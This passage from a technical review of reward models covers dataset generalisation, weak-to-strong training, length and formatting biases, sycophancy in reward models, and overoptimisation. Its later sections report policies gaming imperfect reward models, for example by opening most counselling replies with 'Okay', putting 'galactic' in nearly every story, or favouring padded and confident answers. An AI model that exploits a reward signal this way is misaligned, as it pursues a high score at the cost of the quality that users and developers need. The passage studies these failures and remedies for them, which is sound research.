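| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

On each test, the model trained on the matching dataset led by 4 to 12 points. Differences in who judged the responses could explain this, since GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback while people judged HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful (the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF). Differences in the text could too, as chosen responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues say their tests can't separate these causes.

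Training on a different dataset doesn't always lower accuracy. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmlessness, the model trained on comparisons from that dataset scored 89.3%, while models trained on two other harmlessness datasets scored 92.6% and 96.5%. Le and colleagues don't explain this, but it shows that the held-out accuracy of a model trained on a dataset isn't an upper limit for models trained on other data.

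### Learning from a weaker judge

Le and colleagues mainly study weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels data for a large one. Researchers use this setup to imitate a situation that may arise as language models improve, where people can no longer judge the models' work reliably. In this paper, the small model, or teacher, had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and learned from half of a dataset with its original labels. It then gave a probability for each pair in the other half, and an 8-billion-parameter student learned from those probabilities.

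Students often score higher than their teachers on the dataset they were trained on without predicting preferences well on other datasets. A Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 reached 75.7% accuracy on that dataset, against 74.0% for its teacher, but only 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful. A Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with an extra term to make it more confident scored 1.2 points higher than its teacher on that dataset, but 0.4 points lower on Anthropic Harmless.

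Those examples support the paper's title, but the full results are more positive. With the simplest method, students beat their teachers on unfamiliar datasets in 22 of 24 cases, though they averaged 6.4 points below a model trained on the new dataset itself. In Le and colleagues' comparison, models trained on the original dataset's correct labels were still 5.2 points behind, so most of the gap comes from changing datasets and only the remaining 1.2 points from the teacher's mistakes.

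### Keeping what the base model knew

A reward model begins with a random scalar head on top of a well-trained network. The first updates therefore push the hidden states in directions that depend on that random head, and this can damage features that would have helped on unfamiliar text. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried to limit the damage by keeping the old unembedding matrix next to the new head. Both use the same hidden states, and training minimises

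$$\mathcal{L}=(1-a)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}+a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

where a sets the balance. In the version that worked best, the second loss falls as the model makes the chosen response more probable, so the hidden states have to remain useful for writing text.

They trained Gemma 2B on pairs from Unified-Feedback and tested it on held-out pairs and on two other collections, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

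| Method | Training pairs | Held-out | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network, new head only | 400,000 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary training | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Three models combined | 400,000 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| With the text loss | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| Ordinary training | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| With the text loss | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

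The text loss helped more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, and more when there were few comparisons to train on. With a tenth of the data, the regularised model was more accurate than the ordinary one on both unfamiliar tests. The frozen network preserves everything from pretraining but was the least accurate, so the hidden states do need to change.

Le and colleagues' remedy for weak-to-strong training, which they call anchoring, works on the hidden states directly. They keep a frozen copy of the base model, run it on the same text and add a penalty for moving away from it:

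$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+\lambda\sum_{y}\frac{1}{T_y d}\sum_{t=1}^{T_y}\lVert h_t-h_t^{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

The outer sum covers the two responses in a pair, T_y is the number of tokens in response y, and d is the number of entries in a hidden state. If a hidden state had two entries and moved from (1, 2) to (1.5, 2), that token's penalty would be 0.25 / 2 = 0.125. The constant λ was 0.0001, and larger values made the students worse. The frozen copy adds about 14% to training time and isn't needed afterwards.

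Anchoring cut the average gap on unfamiliar datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points. On Anthropic Helpful, it raised the accuracy of the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 from 54.4% to 61.2% but lowered the Qwen student's from 59.4% to 56.8%, below its teacher's. Le and colleagues had chosen λ using the Llama HelpSteer3 setting, so the Llama result may be slightly inflated. Stopping training early or training fewer weights helped the Llama student less. Penalising changes to the weights instead of the hidden states gave slightly better accuracy on UltraFeedback but clearly worse accuracy on Anthropic Helpful.

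Later evidence therefore supports staying near the base model, but only as a partial remedy. Anchoring removed all but 0.2 points of the accuracy loss due to weak labels, but could do little about the 5.2 points lost to the change of dataset. Christian and colleagues also found a lasting gap in values between two reward models trained with a text loss, which suggests that the base model's errors may survive too.

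### More prompts

Adding data is the obvious alternative to changing the loss. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much this helps on new prompts. One language model wrote all the responses for both training and testing, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model provided all the labels, so only the prompts were new in testing. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 2 and 1,000 prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They then used these models for best-of-n on 128 other prompts, chose the n that worked best, and scored the result with the large reward model.

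The improvement grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about four fifths as much improvement as going from 600 to 6,000, but takes fifty times as many extra comparisons.

Their explanation treats the quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M responses. If a share p of them would suit a new prompt, a policy can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM known responses, and the best of many draws from a bell curve rises slowly with their number. The gain over an average response is at most

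$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$$

With p at 1%, the limit is 2.3σ for 600 comparisons and 4.2σ for 300,000. This model is oversimplified because it assumes that learning about one response reveals nothing about any other, and reward models are useful because that assumption is false. The model accounts for generalisation only through the value of p.

The curve nevertheless fits well, explaining 99.2% of the variation for the smallest reward model, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%, and the square root was clearly better only for the larger models. Growth was also slow when the team added realistic noise that flipped about a third of the labels. The team measured quality with another reward model throughout, so human ratings might follow a different curve.

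### Larger models and better data

Liu and colleagues trained every size of Skywork-Reward-V2 on the same curated pairs, so comparing the models can show the effect of size. The PPE benchmark has separate parts for human votes and correct answers.

| Base model | RewardBench 2 | PPE human votes | PPE correctness | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 61.3 | 65.3 | 68.3 | 70.9 |
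| Qwen3 1.7B | 68.3 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.5 | 69.5 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.2 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 79.3 |

Larger models did better on every benchmark in the table, though the last step, from 4 to 8 billion parameters, brought the smallest gain on each. Accuracy in predicting human votes improved least, by 5 points compared with 17 on RewardBench 2, perhaps because voters disagree so much that there is less to predict. Data seems to matter at least as much as size. Skywork's previous 27-billion-parameter model averaged 71.2, about the same as its new 0.6-billion-parameter model, although the new one also has a newer base model. Several developers modified the loss or the architecture of the older model, and all their variants did worse on average than the original.

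A higher score on one benchmark doesn't always mean that reward models have improved more generally. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that raising the score on the first RewardBench from about 80 to above 90 didn't reliably improve scores on newer tests. Of the top 20 models on that benchmark, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

For generative judges, size helps less with stated preferences. On *RMGAP*, a judge with 235 billion parameters beat one with 7 billion by only 3 points on pairs, and neither was very consistent across paraphrases. In creative writing, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found that training with larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. However, a separate 32-billion-parameter judge rated the policies.

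### What scale doesn't teach

In WorldPM, the widest study of scale, Wang and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of forum answers, with votes as labels. They first compared forums by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. StackExchange gave the best accuracy on the first RewardBench, 84.4%, against 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board still scored 83.3%. On human votes about general chat, it scored 62.9%, about the same as the 62.8% of the model trained on the whole site. This is some of the strongest evidence that reward models generalise to new topics, and it fits Puri and Prakash's finding that a preference learned in one field spreads to others.

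In the full runs, the effect of scale depended on what the test measured. On responses with planted errors, or polished responses that missed the point, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. On questions with a known answer, the larger models improved on more of the tests, while the smaller ones gained little or nothing. On tests of subjective preference, neither more data nor a larger model produced a clear improvement.

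Wang and colleagues suggest that style is the cause. As training went on, their models gave less weight to length and richness of presentation, but the people and AI judges behind some subjective tests still favoured both. A reward model that ignores style therefore scores lower on those tests. A model can learn what StackExchange's users value from fifteen million of their votes, but those votes contain little information about what another group of readers likes.

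## Length, style and other superficial features

Many reward models learn to favour longer responses, because these win more often than they lose in most preference datasets.

### Learning a preference for length

Suppose annotators chose the longer response in 65 of 100 pairs. A predictor that sees only which response is longer, and always picks that one, reaches 65% accuracy. To turn it into a reward model, give the longer response w extra points. The average Bradley–Terry loss is then

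$$-0.65\log\sigma(w)-0.35\log\sigma(-w)$$

which is lowest where σ(w) = 0.65, so w = ln(65/35) = 0.62.

On prompts where the shorter response is better 60% of the time, such as requests for a quick fact, the same rule of choosing the longer response gets 40% of pairs right. The model's loss is 0.80, worse than the 0.69 of a model that gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't bring the estimate of w to zero. Its standard error falls from about 0.21 with 100 pairs to 0.002 with a million, but the estimate converges to 0.62.

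A real reward model also picks up something about quality, which might make length redundant. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out when it does. They divide a response's features into core ones, which determine how good it is, and spurious ones, which only go along with quality in the training data. They analyse DPO, which shares the Bradley–Terry loss, for scores that are weighted sums of fixed features, and they assume that score gaps are small. Take one quality feature and one length feature, each scaled so that the average squared difference within a pair is 1. With β = 1, their solution gives length a weight of

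$$w_L=\frac{2\,(m_L-\rho\,m_Q)}{1-\rho^2}$$

Here m_L and m_Q are the chosen response's average lead in length and in quality, and ρ measures how strongly the two differences are correlated. In the example, m_L is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. If ρ is 0, length's weight is 0.6, close to the exact 0.62. If ρ is 0.5 and m_Q is 0.4, quality accounts for 0.2 of the lead in length, and the remaining 0.1 gives length a weight of 0.27.

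A reward model can learn a spurious weight on length because chosen responses are longer on average, or because length correlates with quality and receives some of the weight that belongs to quality. Moya and colleagues prove that either cause generally leaves a nonzero weight, even with unlimited data.

The word "generally" is needed because the two effects can cancel. They cancel when m_L = ρm_Q. This approximation gives that equality if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model on quality alone and the reward model measures quality perfectly. The theorem is therefore most relevant when annotators like length for its own sake, or when the reward model measures quality imperfectly and uses length as a proxy for the part it misses. The second condition probably holds for every reward model in use.

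In one of the team's experiments, a small neural network learned from artificial data in which spurious features correlated with quality. Its accuracy was about 25% on test data with the correlation reversed, and stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

### Training on ties

To remedy this, Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, and labelling the winner at random. If the model scores one response in a tie 2 points higher than the other, the loss is 0.13 when that response is labelled the winner and 2.13 when the other is, an average of 1.13. With no gap, the loss is 0.69. Training therefore shrinks the gap, and because the responses are equally good, it can do so only by reducing the weights on spurious features.

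They tested this by training Llama 3.2 1B with DPO to choose between two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Lobby size, building age and number of employees didn't, but they went with quality almost perfectly in training. Adding ties that made up 30% of the data gave these results:

| Test | Ordinary training | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlation as in training | 92% | 92% |
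| No correlation | 74% | 83% |
| Reversed correlation | 64% | 87% |

Ties that differed little in spurious features helped less, reaching 77% on the reversed test. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore suggest training on the ties whose two responses an already trained model scores most differently, since the model learns nothing from a tie whose responses it scores equally. In one test, they inserted emojis into pairs of safe and unsafe responses. The safe response usually had more emojis than the unsafe one in training and fewer in testing. Accuracy was 68.4% with 500 ties chosen by this rule and 59.3% with 500 random ties.

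Tie training still requires finding pairs of equally good responses. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the research, acknowledges that this may be difficult in some domains. If the judge is swayed by polish when deciding which responses are equal, ties can't correct for that. One advantage is that nobody has to list the spurious features in advance, as long as some of the tied pairs differ in them. All of these experiments used small models and partly or wholly artificial features, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for the remedy.

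### Length in early RLHF

*A Long Way to Go* made length a central concern in 2023. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack contains votes on technical answers, and RLCD contains pairs of replies made by prompting a model for a better and a worse one. They then trained policies against these reward models and grouped the responses by length to measure how much of the rise in reward remained among responses of similar length.

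| Dataset | Longer response chosen | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 27% |

The correlations are among eight responses to the same prompt, so differences between prompts don't explain them. The model had learned a strong preference from a mild imbalance in the data. On WebGPT, the reward model was only six points more accurate than always picking the longer response, and nearly all of the policy's gain in reward came from writing longer responses.

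Singhal and colleagues also looked at individual training pairs and found that the models gave the two responses in most pairs nearly equal scores. The models' confident predictions tended to favour the longer response, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter response was the preferred one.

Next, they replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. Policies trained this way beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, against 58% and 63% with the learned reward models. Language models judged these comparisons and may favour length, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the length-trained policy averaged 118 tokens per response, while picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%. The length-trained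 policy's win rate on WebGPT fell to 53% without the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training for length with that penalty seems to have made the responses fuller as well as longer.

The team then balanced the data by removing pairs in which the longer response won. This brought the correlation to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack, but accuracy on WebGPT fell to 52.6%, which suggests the model had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

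Balancing can also overcorrect. Keeping only 35 of the 65 longer winners in the example multiplies the odds of a longer response winning by 35/65, which subtracts 0.62 from the weight on length. If annotators liked length itself, the new weight is zero, as intended. But if the longer responses won only because they were better, the weight was already zero and balancing lowers it to −0.62. The shorter of two equally good responses then wins 65% of the time in the balanced data.

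### Correct but plain against wrong but polished

Testing whether a reward model rewards length or quality requires setting the two against each other. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does this with 1,327 prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect response. For safety prompts, the correct response refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one that sounds alarming.

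The team began with detailed responses formatted in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold text. GPT-4o then made two plainer versions of each, one with the Markdown removed and one cut down to a short summary. Three styles of correct response against three styles of incorrect response give nine comparisons per prompt:

- Easy: the correct response has the more elaborate style.
- Normal: both have the same style.
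- Hard: the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

The differences in style can be large. In the chat section, the short correct responses average 40 tokens, while the incorrect ones with Markdown average 489.

In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding seven words of padding about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the false version raised the score to 4.66, an increase about nineteen times as large as the drop caused by the error.

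These are some results from 2024 to 2026. The INF-ORM figures come from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026), and the Skywork-Reward-V2 figures come from Liu, Zeng and colleagues.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
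| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.8 | 79.7 | 52.4 | 40.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 |

The best model of 2024 scored below chance on Hard, and only 28.4% on Hard mathematics. SOLAR scored more than 20 points higher on Hard mathematics but had the opposite fault, because it was less accurate when the correct response was the more elaborate one. A model can therefore score well on Hard either by ignoring style or by penalising elaborate responses, so the gap between Easy and Hard matters too.

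Newer models do much better. The leading one, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averages 92.8 across the Easy, Normal and Hard splits in *Skill-RM*'s comparison from June 2026. Its Hard score must be at least 78.4, since the other two scores can't exceed 100.

Better data seems to explain part of this progress. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on Skywork's earlier dataset and got 42.4% on Hard, against 70.1% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the newer data. The base models also differ, so the data don't account for the whole gap. With the same training data, accuracy also rises with model size, by 15 points on Hard and less than 2 on Easy between the smallest and largest Qwen3 versions in the table.

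An easier test is to compare a reward model's accuracy on pairs from an existing benchmark where the chosen response is longer with its accuracy on pairs where it is shorter. Shinoda and colleagues did this with the first RewardBench. FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3, scored 95.1% when the chosen response was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. The gap was similar for exclamation marks, with 90.8% accuracy when the chosen response had more of them and 71.1% when it had fewer.

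But INF-ORM scored 96.7% and 95.7% on the same length split, which suggests no length bias, and still fell 40 points between Easy and Hard on RM-Bench. The pairs with shorter winners may have been easy for other reasons. For example, RewardBench includes prompts that a model should refuse, and refusals are often short. Sorting existing pairs by length doesn't control for other differences between the responses, so it can miss a bias that controlled rewrites reveal.

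### Five reward models under controlled changes

Fein and colleagues applied controlled changes to five reward models: three versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI, and OpenAssistant's older DeBERTa model.

The test for length bias used word problems from GSM8K. Each problem had an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded.

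All five models failed this test, but in different directions. DeBERTa performed at chance when the solutions had similar lengths and chose the correct one much more often once it was padded, so it was mostly rewarding the padding. Several of the newer models more often ranked the wrong solution above the correct one when the correct one was long. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. The arithmetic of balancing shows one way this could happen, although Skywork's curation involved much more than matching lengths. Alternatively, padding may have introduced small mistakes into some solutions, which a good reward model should penalise.

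One test of hedging put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. A reward model should score a correct answer above an incorrect one whether or not the correct answer is hedged, and should score a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. But accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged, and all five models preferred wrong answers stated directly to the same answers with a hedge. Training a policy on such scores would reward it for sounding certain even when it is guessing.

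The team also attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. If the scores reflected which questions the reward model could judge correctly, the high-confidence version would score highest on the questions it got right and the low-confidence version on the others. The table gives this correlation and two results on sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. In the sycophancy tests, the prompt included an answer suggested by the user, and the team kept only the questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion.

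| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion | Confidence correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | 0.00 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 0.07 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 0.18 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 0.27 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 0.35 |

The Allen Institute's model is clearly sycophantic, since it almost always favours the user's answer when that answer is right and still does so more than half the time when it is wrong. The Skywork Llama model is harder to interpret. It had answered every one of these questions correctly, yet when the user suggested the right answer, it switched to a wrong one in 10.7% of cases. Deference to the user can't explain those switches, so some of its 30.8% may come from scores that shift whenever the prompt changes rather than from a bias towards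 the user's view.

The models' accuracy also depended on the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice list, varying by 2% to 28% as that option moved between A and D. DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option, and the newer models each favoured at least one position.

The remaining bias is towards the writing of particular language models. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 responses from 24 language models and calculated how probable each was under each of ten language models, compared with its median probability under the other nine. A response that is unusually probable under Qwen2.5 7B, for example, counts as written in that model's style. This measure's correlation with reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for each reward model it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some language models. The evidence for this bias is the weakest of the five because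 the study didn't hold content fixed. A language model whose style earns high scores may simply write better answers, as some did in PRISM.

A simple correction to the hidden states reduced the biases about length, hedging and position but not the other two.

### Comparison with human annotators

A reward model's job is to match its annotators' tastes, even shallow ones, so a bias is more serious when it is stronger in the model than in people. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues looked for such excess bias towards length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They made pairs of responses in which one had more of a feature than the other, then compared the choices of reward models and language-model judges with those of people.

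The models preferred the response with more of the feature in over 60% of cases, and their preferences differed from people's about 40% of the time. In training data, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human labels but +0.36 with the labels of a strong reward model. People slightly disliked these features on average, so the reward model's preference for them was not just an exaggerated human preference.

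Length is a better example of reward models exaggerating a human preference. In the data from *A Long Way to Go*, raters preferred the longer response in 56% of comparisons in one dataset, and voters preferred it in 60% in another. The correlations between the reward models' scores and length were 0.72 and 0.55 respectively.

### When length and formatting matter to the reader

People sometimes want a long answer, and numbered steps for removing candle wax are easier to follow than a paragraph. *A Long Way to Go* acknowledges that length may be a legitimate goal when it adds information. A correlation between score and length therefore does not by itself establish a bias, and researchers have to control for other differences between the answers.

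One option is to hold the wording fixed. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, define format bias as the score gap between a Markdown response and the same text with the markup removed. This isolates formatting, but a gap isn't always a fault, since headings and lists can help a reader. It also doesn't work for length, because making a response longer means adding words. Fixing correctness instead, as RM-Bench and Fein and colleagues do, gives a stricter standard, under which a reward model may favour length or lists as much as its users do, provided that this never makes it score a wrong answer above a right one.

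The length results can be checked against this standard. If reward models favoured long responses only because they contain more useful information, a long wrong answer should have no advantage over a short right one. In 2024, the top model's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 46.6% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2, it still falls from 85.7% to 70.1%. The objection doesn't explain either drop. It also doesn't justify the newer models ranking wrong solutions above padded correct ones in the GSM8K test, although it is reasonable to prefer a 171-word solution to a padded one of 477 words.

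The objection does hold against raw correlations. Fein and colleagues count the Skywork Llama model among those that penalise verbosity when correctness is fixed, yet its scores on RewardBench 2 have a correlation of 0.27 with length, which on its own would suggest a mild preference for long responses. The raw correlation mixes responses to different prompts, some of which call for longer answers. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models.

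When two correct answers differ in length, which one is better depends on the reader, and none of these tests can determine it. If the prompt asks for a brief reply, the longer one doesn't follow the instruction, and a benchmark such as *RMGAP* can count a preference for it as an error. If the prompt doesn't mention length, the only evidence is what people choose, and different groups may choose differently.

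## What happens when a policy is trained against the score

A reward model that slightly overrates headings will rank a few held-out pairs wrongly, but a policy trained against it may put headings on everything. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those whose scores are too high. Optimisation is therefore a harder test than held-out pairs, which were collected without regard to the reward model's mistakes.

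### Best-of-16 with an imperfect score

Suppose the quality of a policy's responses to a prompt follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The reward model then ranks a random pair of responses correctly 75% of the time.

The best of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the expected top score is 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. The expected quality q of a response with score r is

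$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid r]=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,r$$

where σ_q² and σ_e² are the variances of quality and error. They are equal here, so quality accounts for half the score. The winner has an expected quality of 1.25 and an expected error of 1.25, although the errors of all sixteen responses average zero. With perfect scoring, the winner's expected quality would be 1.77.

Error of this kind increases the number of responses needed to reach a given quality. Reaching 1.25 takes 16 responses with the imperfect score, when perfect scoring would need about 6. Choosing from more responses still raises the expected quality, to 2.29 with 1,000 responses, because a higher score always implies a higher expected quality.

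*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that is the same for every response, such as a prompt offset, does no damage. The damage depends on how the errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

### When more optimisation lowers quality

Now suppose that one response in a hundred opens with a stock phrase that the reward model overrates, and that these responses have a quality of −2 but a score of 10. Random pairs seldom include one, so pair accuracy falls only from 75% to 73.6%. In best-of-n, however, the chance that at least one of the n responses has the phrase is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and a response with the phrase then nearly always wins.

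| Responses to choose from | Chance that the phrase wins | Expected score | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 15% | 3.6 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 47% | 6.5 | −0.08 |
| 256 | 92% | 9.5 | −1.69 |

As best-of-n chooses from more responses, the score keeps rising, but quality peaks at around 11 responses and then collapses. The reward model overrates every response that contains a particular phrase. Reinforcement learning can exploit this error further than best-of-n can, because each update makes the policy use the phrase more often.

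Independent errors can also make quality fall if their distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few errors are enormous. The largest of 1,000 errors might be in the hundreds, while the best of 1,000 responses has a quality of only about 3.2. The response with the largest error then gets the highest score, though its quality is average. As n grows, quality rises at first and then falls back towards that of a random response. It doesn't fall below that level, because independent errors are as likely to inflate the scores of good responses as bad ones.

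Quality can change in several ways when a policy is trained against an imperfect score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality could rise and then fall, improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

### The curves of 2022 and later work

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. A fixed "gold" reward model took the place of human annotators and labelled the comparisons used to train other reward models. The researchers then optimised policies against those models and tracked the gold score. It first rose roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then declined. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve

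$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it learned from. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the gold score is 1 at a divergence of 1, peaks at 1.79 at a divergence of 20, and is back to zero at 148.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for this exact formula is weak. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimisation can begin before a policy has finished its first pass through the data.

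Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad and colleagues supply one with their bell-curve model of response quality. A policy with KL divergence K can then gain at most σ√(2K), however good the scores are. Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.84, which gives a limit of 1.92σ, close to the 1.77 in the example. Adding the limit set by M comparisons, of which a share p of the responses suits a new prompt, gives

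$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

In this model, letting the policy drift further than log(1 + 2pM), where M is the number of comparisons, brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. With p at 1%, that limit is 6.4 for 30,000 comparisons and 8.7 for 300,000, so ten times the data raises the limit by only 2.3.

### Combining several reward models

An early remedy was to score each response with an ensemble, a group of separately trained reward models. If their errors are independent, averaging four models cuts the error variance in the best-of-16 example from 1 to 0.25 and raises the winner's expected quality from 1.25 to 1.58. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all four models share, such as overrating the same stock phrase.

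Thomas Coste and colleagues tested more cautious rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), such as using the lowest score that any ensemble member gives, again with a gold reward model in place of people. These rules nearly eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n. In reinforcement learning they reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their members had been pretrained separately than when only the fine-tuning differed, but some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar errors. Reward models that share a base model or a preference dataset are likely to have this problem.

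### "Okay" and "galactic"

In October 2026, Baldo and colleagues showed what overoptimisation looks like in a recent policy, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on two tasks. In one, the policy wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the other, it wrote short stories, and the reward model was trained on people's preferences between stories.

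The team measured quality with outside benchmarks. In MindEval, the policy counsels 50 simulated patients, and a language model rates the conversations from 1 to 6. In EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a language model scores 96 stories from 0 to 100. The table compares training on the reward model alone with training using Dynalize, the team's remedy.

| Task | Training | Benchmark at its peak | Benchmark at step 200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
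|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the score rose throughout training in both tasks, while the benchmarks peaked and then declined. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies opened with "Okay", up from almost none. Almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

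A reward model that scores each reply separately can't detect that a policy keeps opening replies with "Okay", which is a problem only when repeated. The largest decline in MindEval was in the rating for natural, unformulaic communication, which fell from 3.29 at the benchmark's peak to an average of 2.52 over the last 50 steps.

Some replies also got the patient's meaning wrong. One patient mentioned meeting their wife after her dentist's appointment and having ice cream together, and the policy's reply was a question about what she was like "on that first date".

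The habits also spread to the reasoning the policy writes before its answer, even though the reward model doesn't score that reasoning. In the story task, the share of reasoning texts that named the prompts' source subreddit rose from 1% to 59%.

### Penalties that change during training

Dynalize keeps the reward model and subtracts penalties for faults that emerge during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, each with its score and a label showing whether it scored above the average for its prompt. The language model looks for faults that the high-scoring responses share and can add one penalty to a list. At step 37 of the counselling run, for instance, it added a penalty for asking two or more separate questions at once.

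A smaller language model then checks every response against the whole list. The reward becomes

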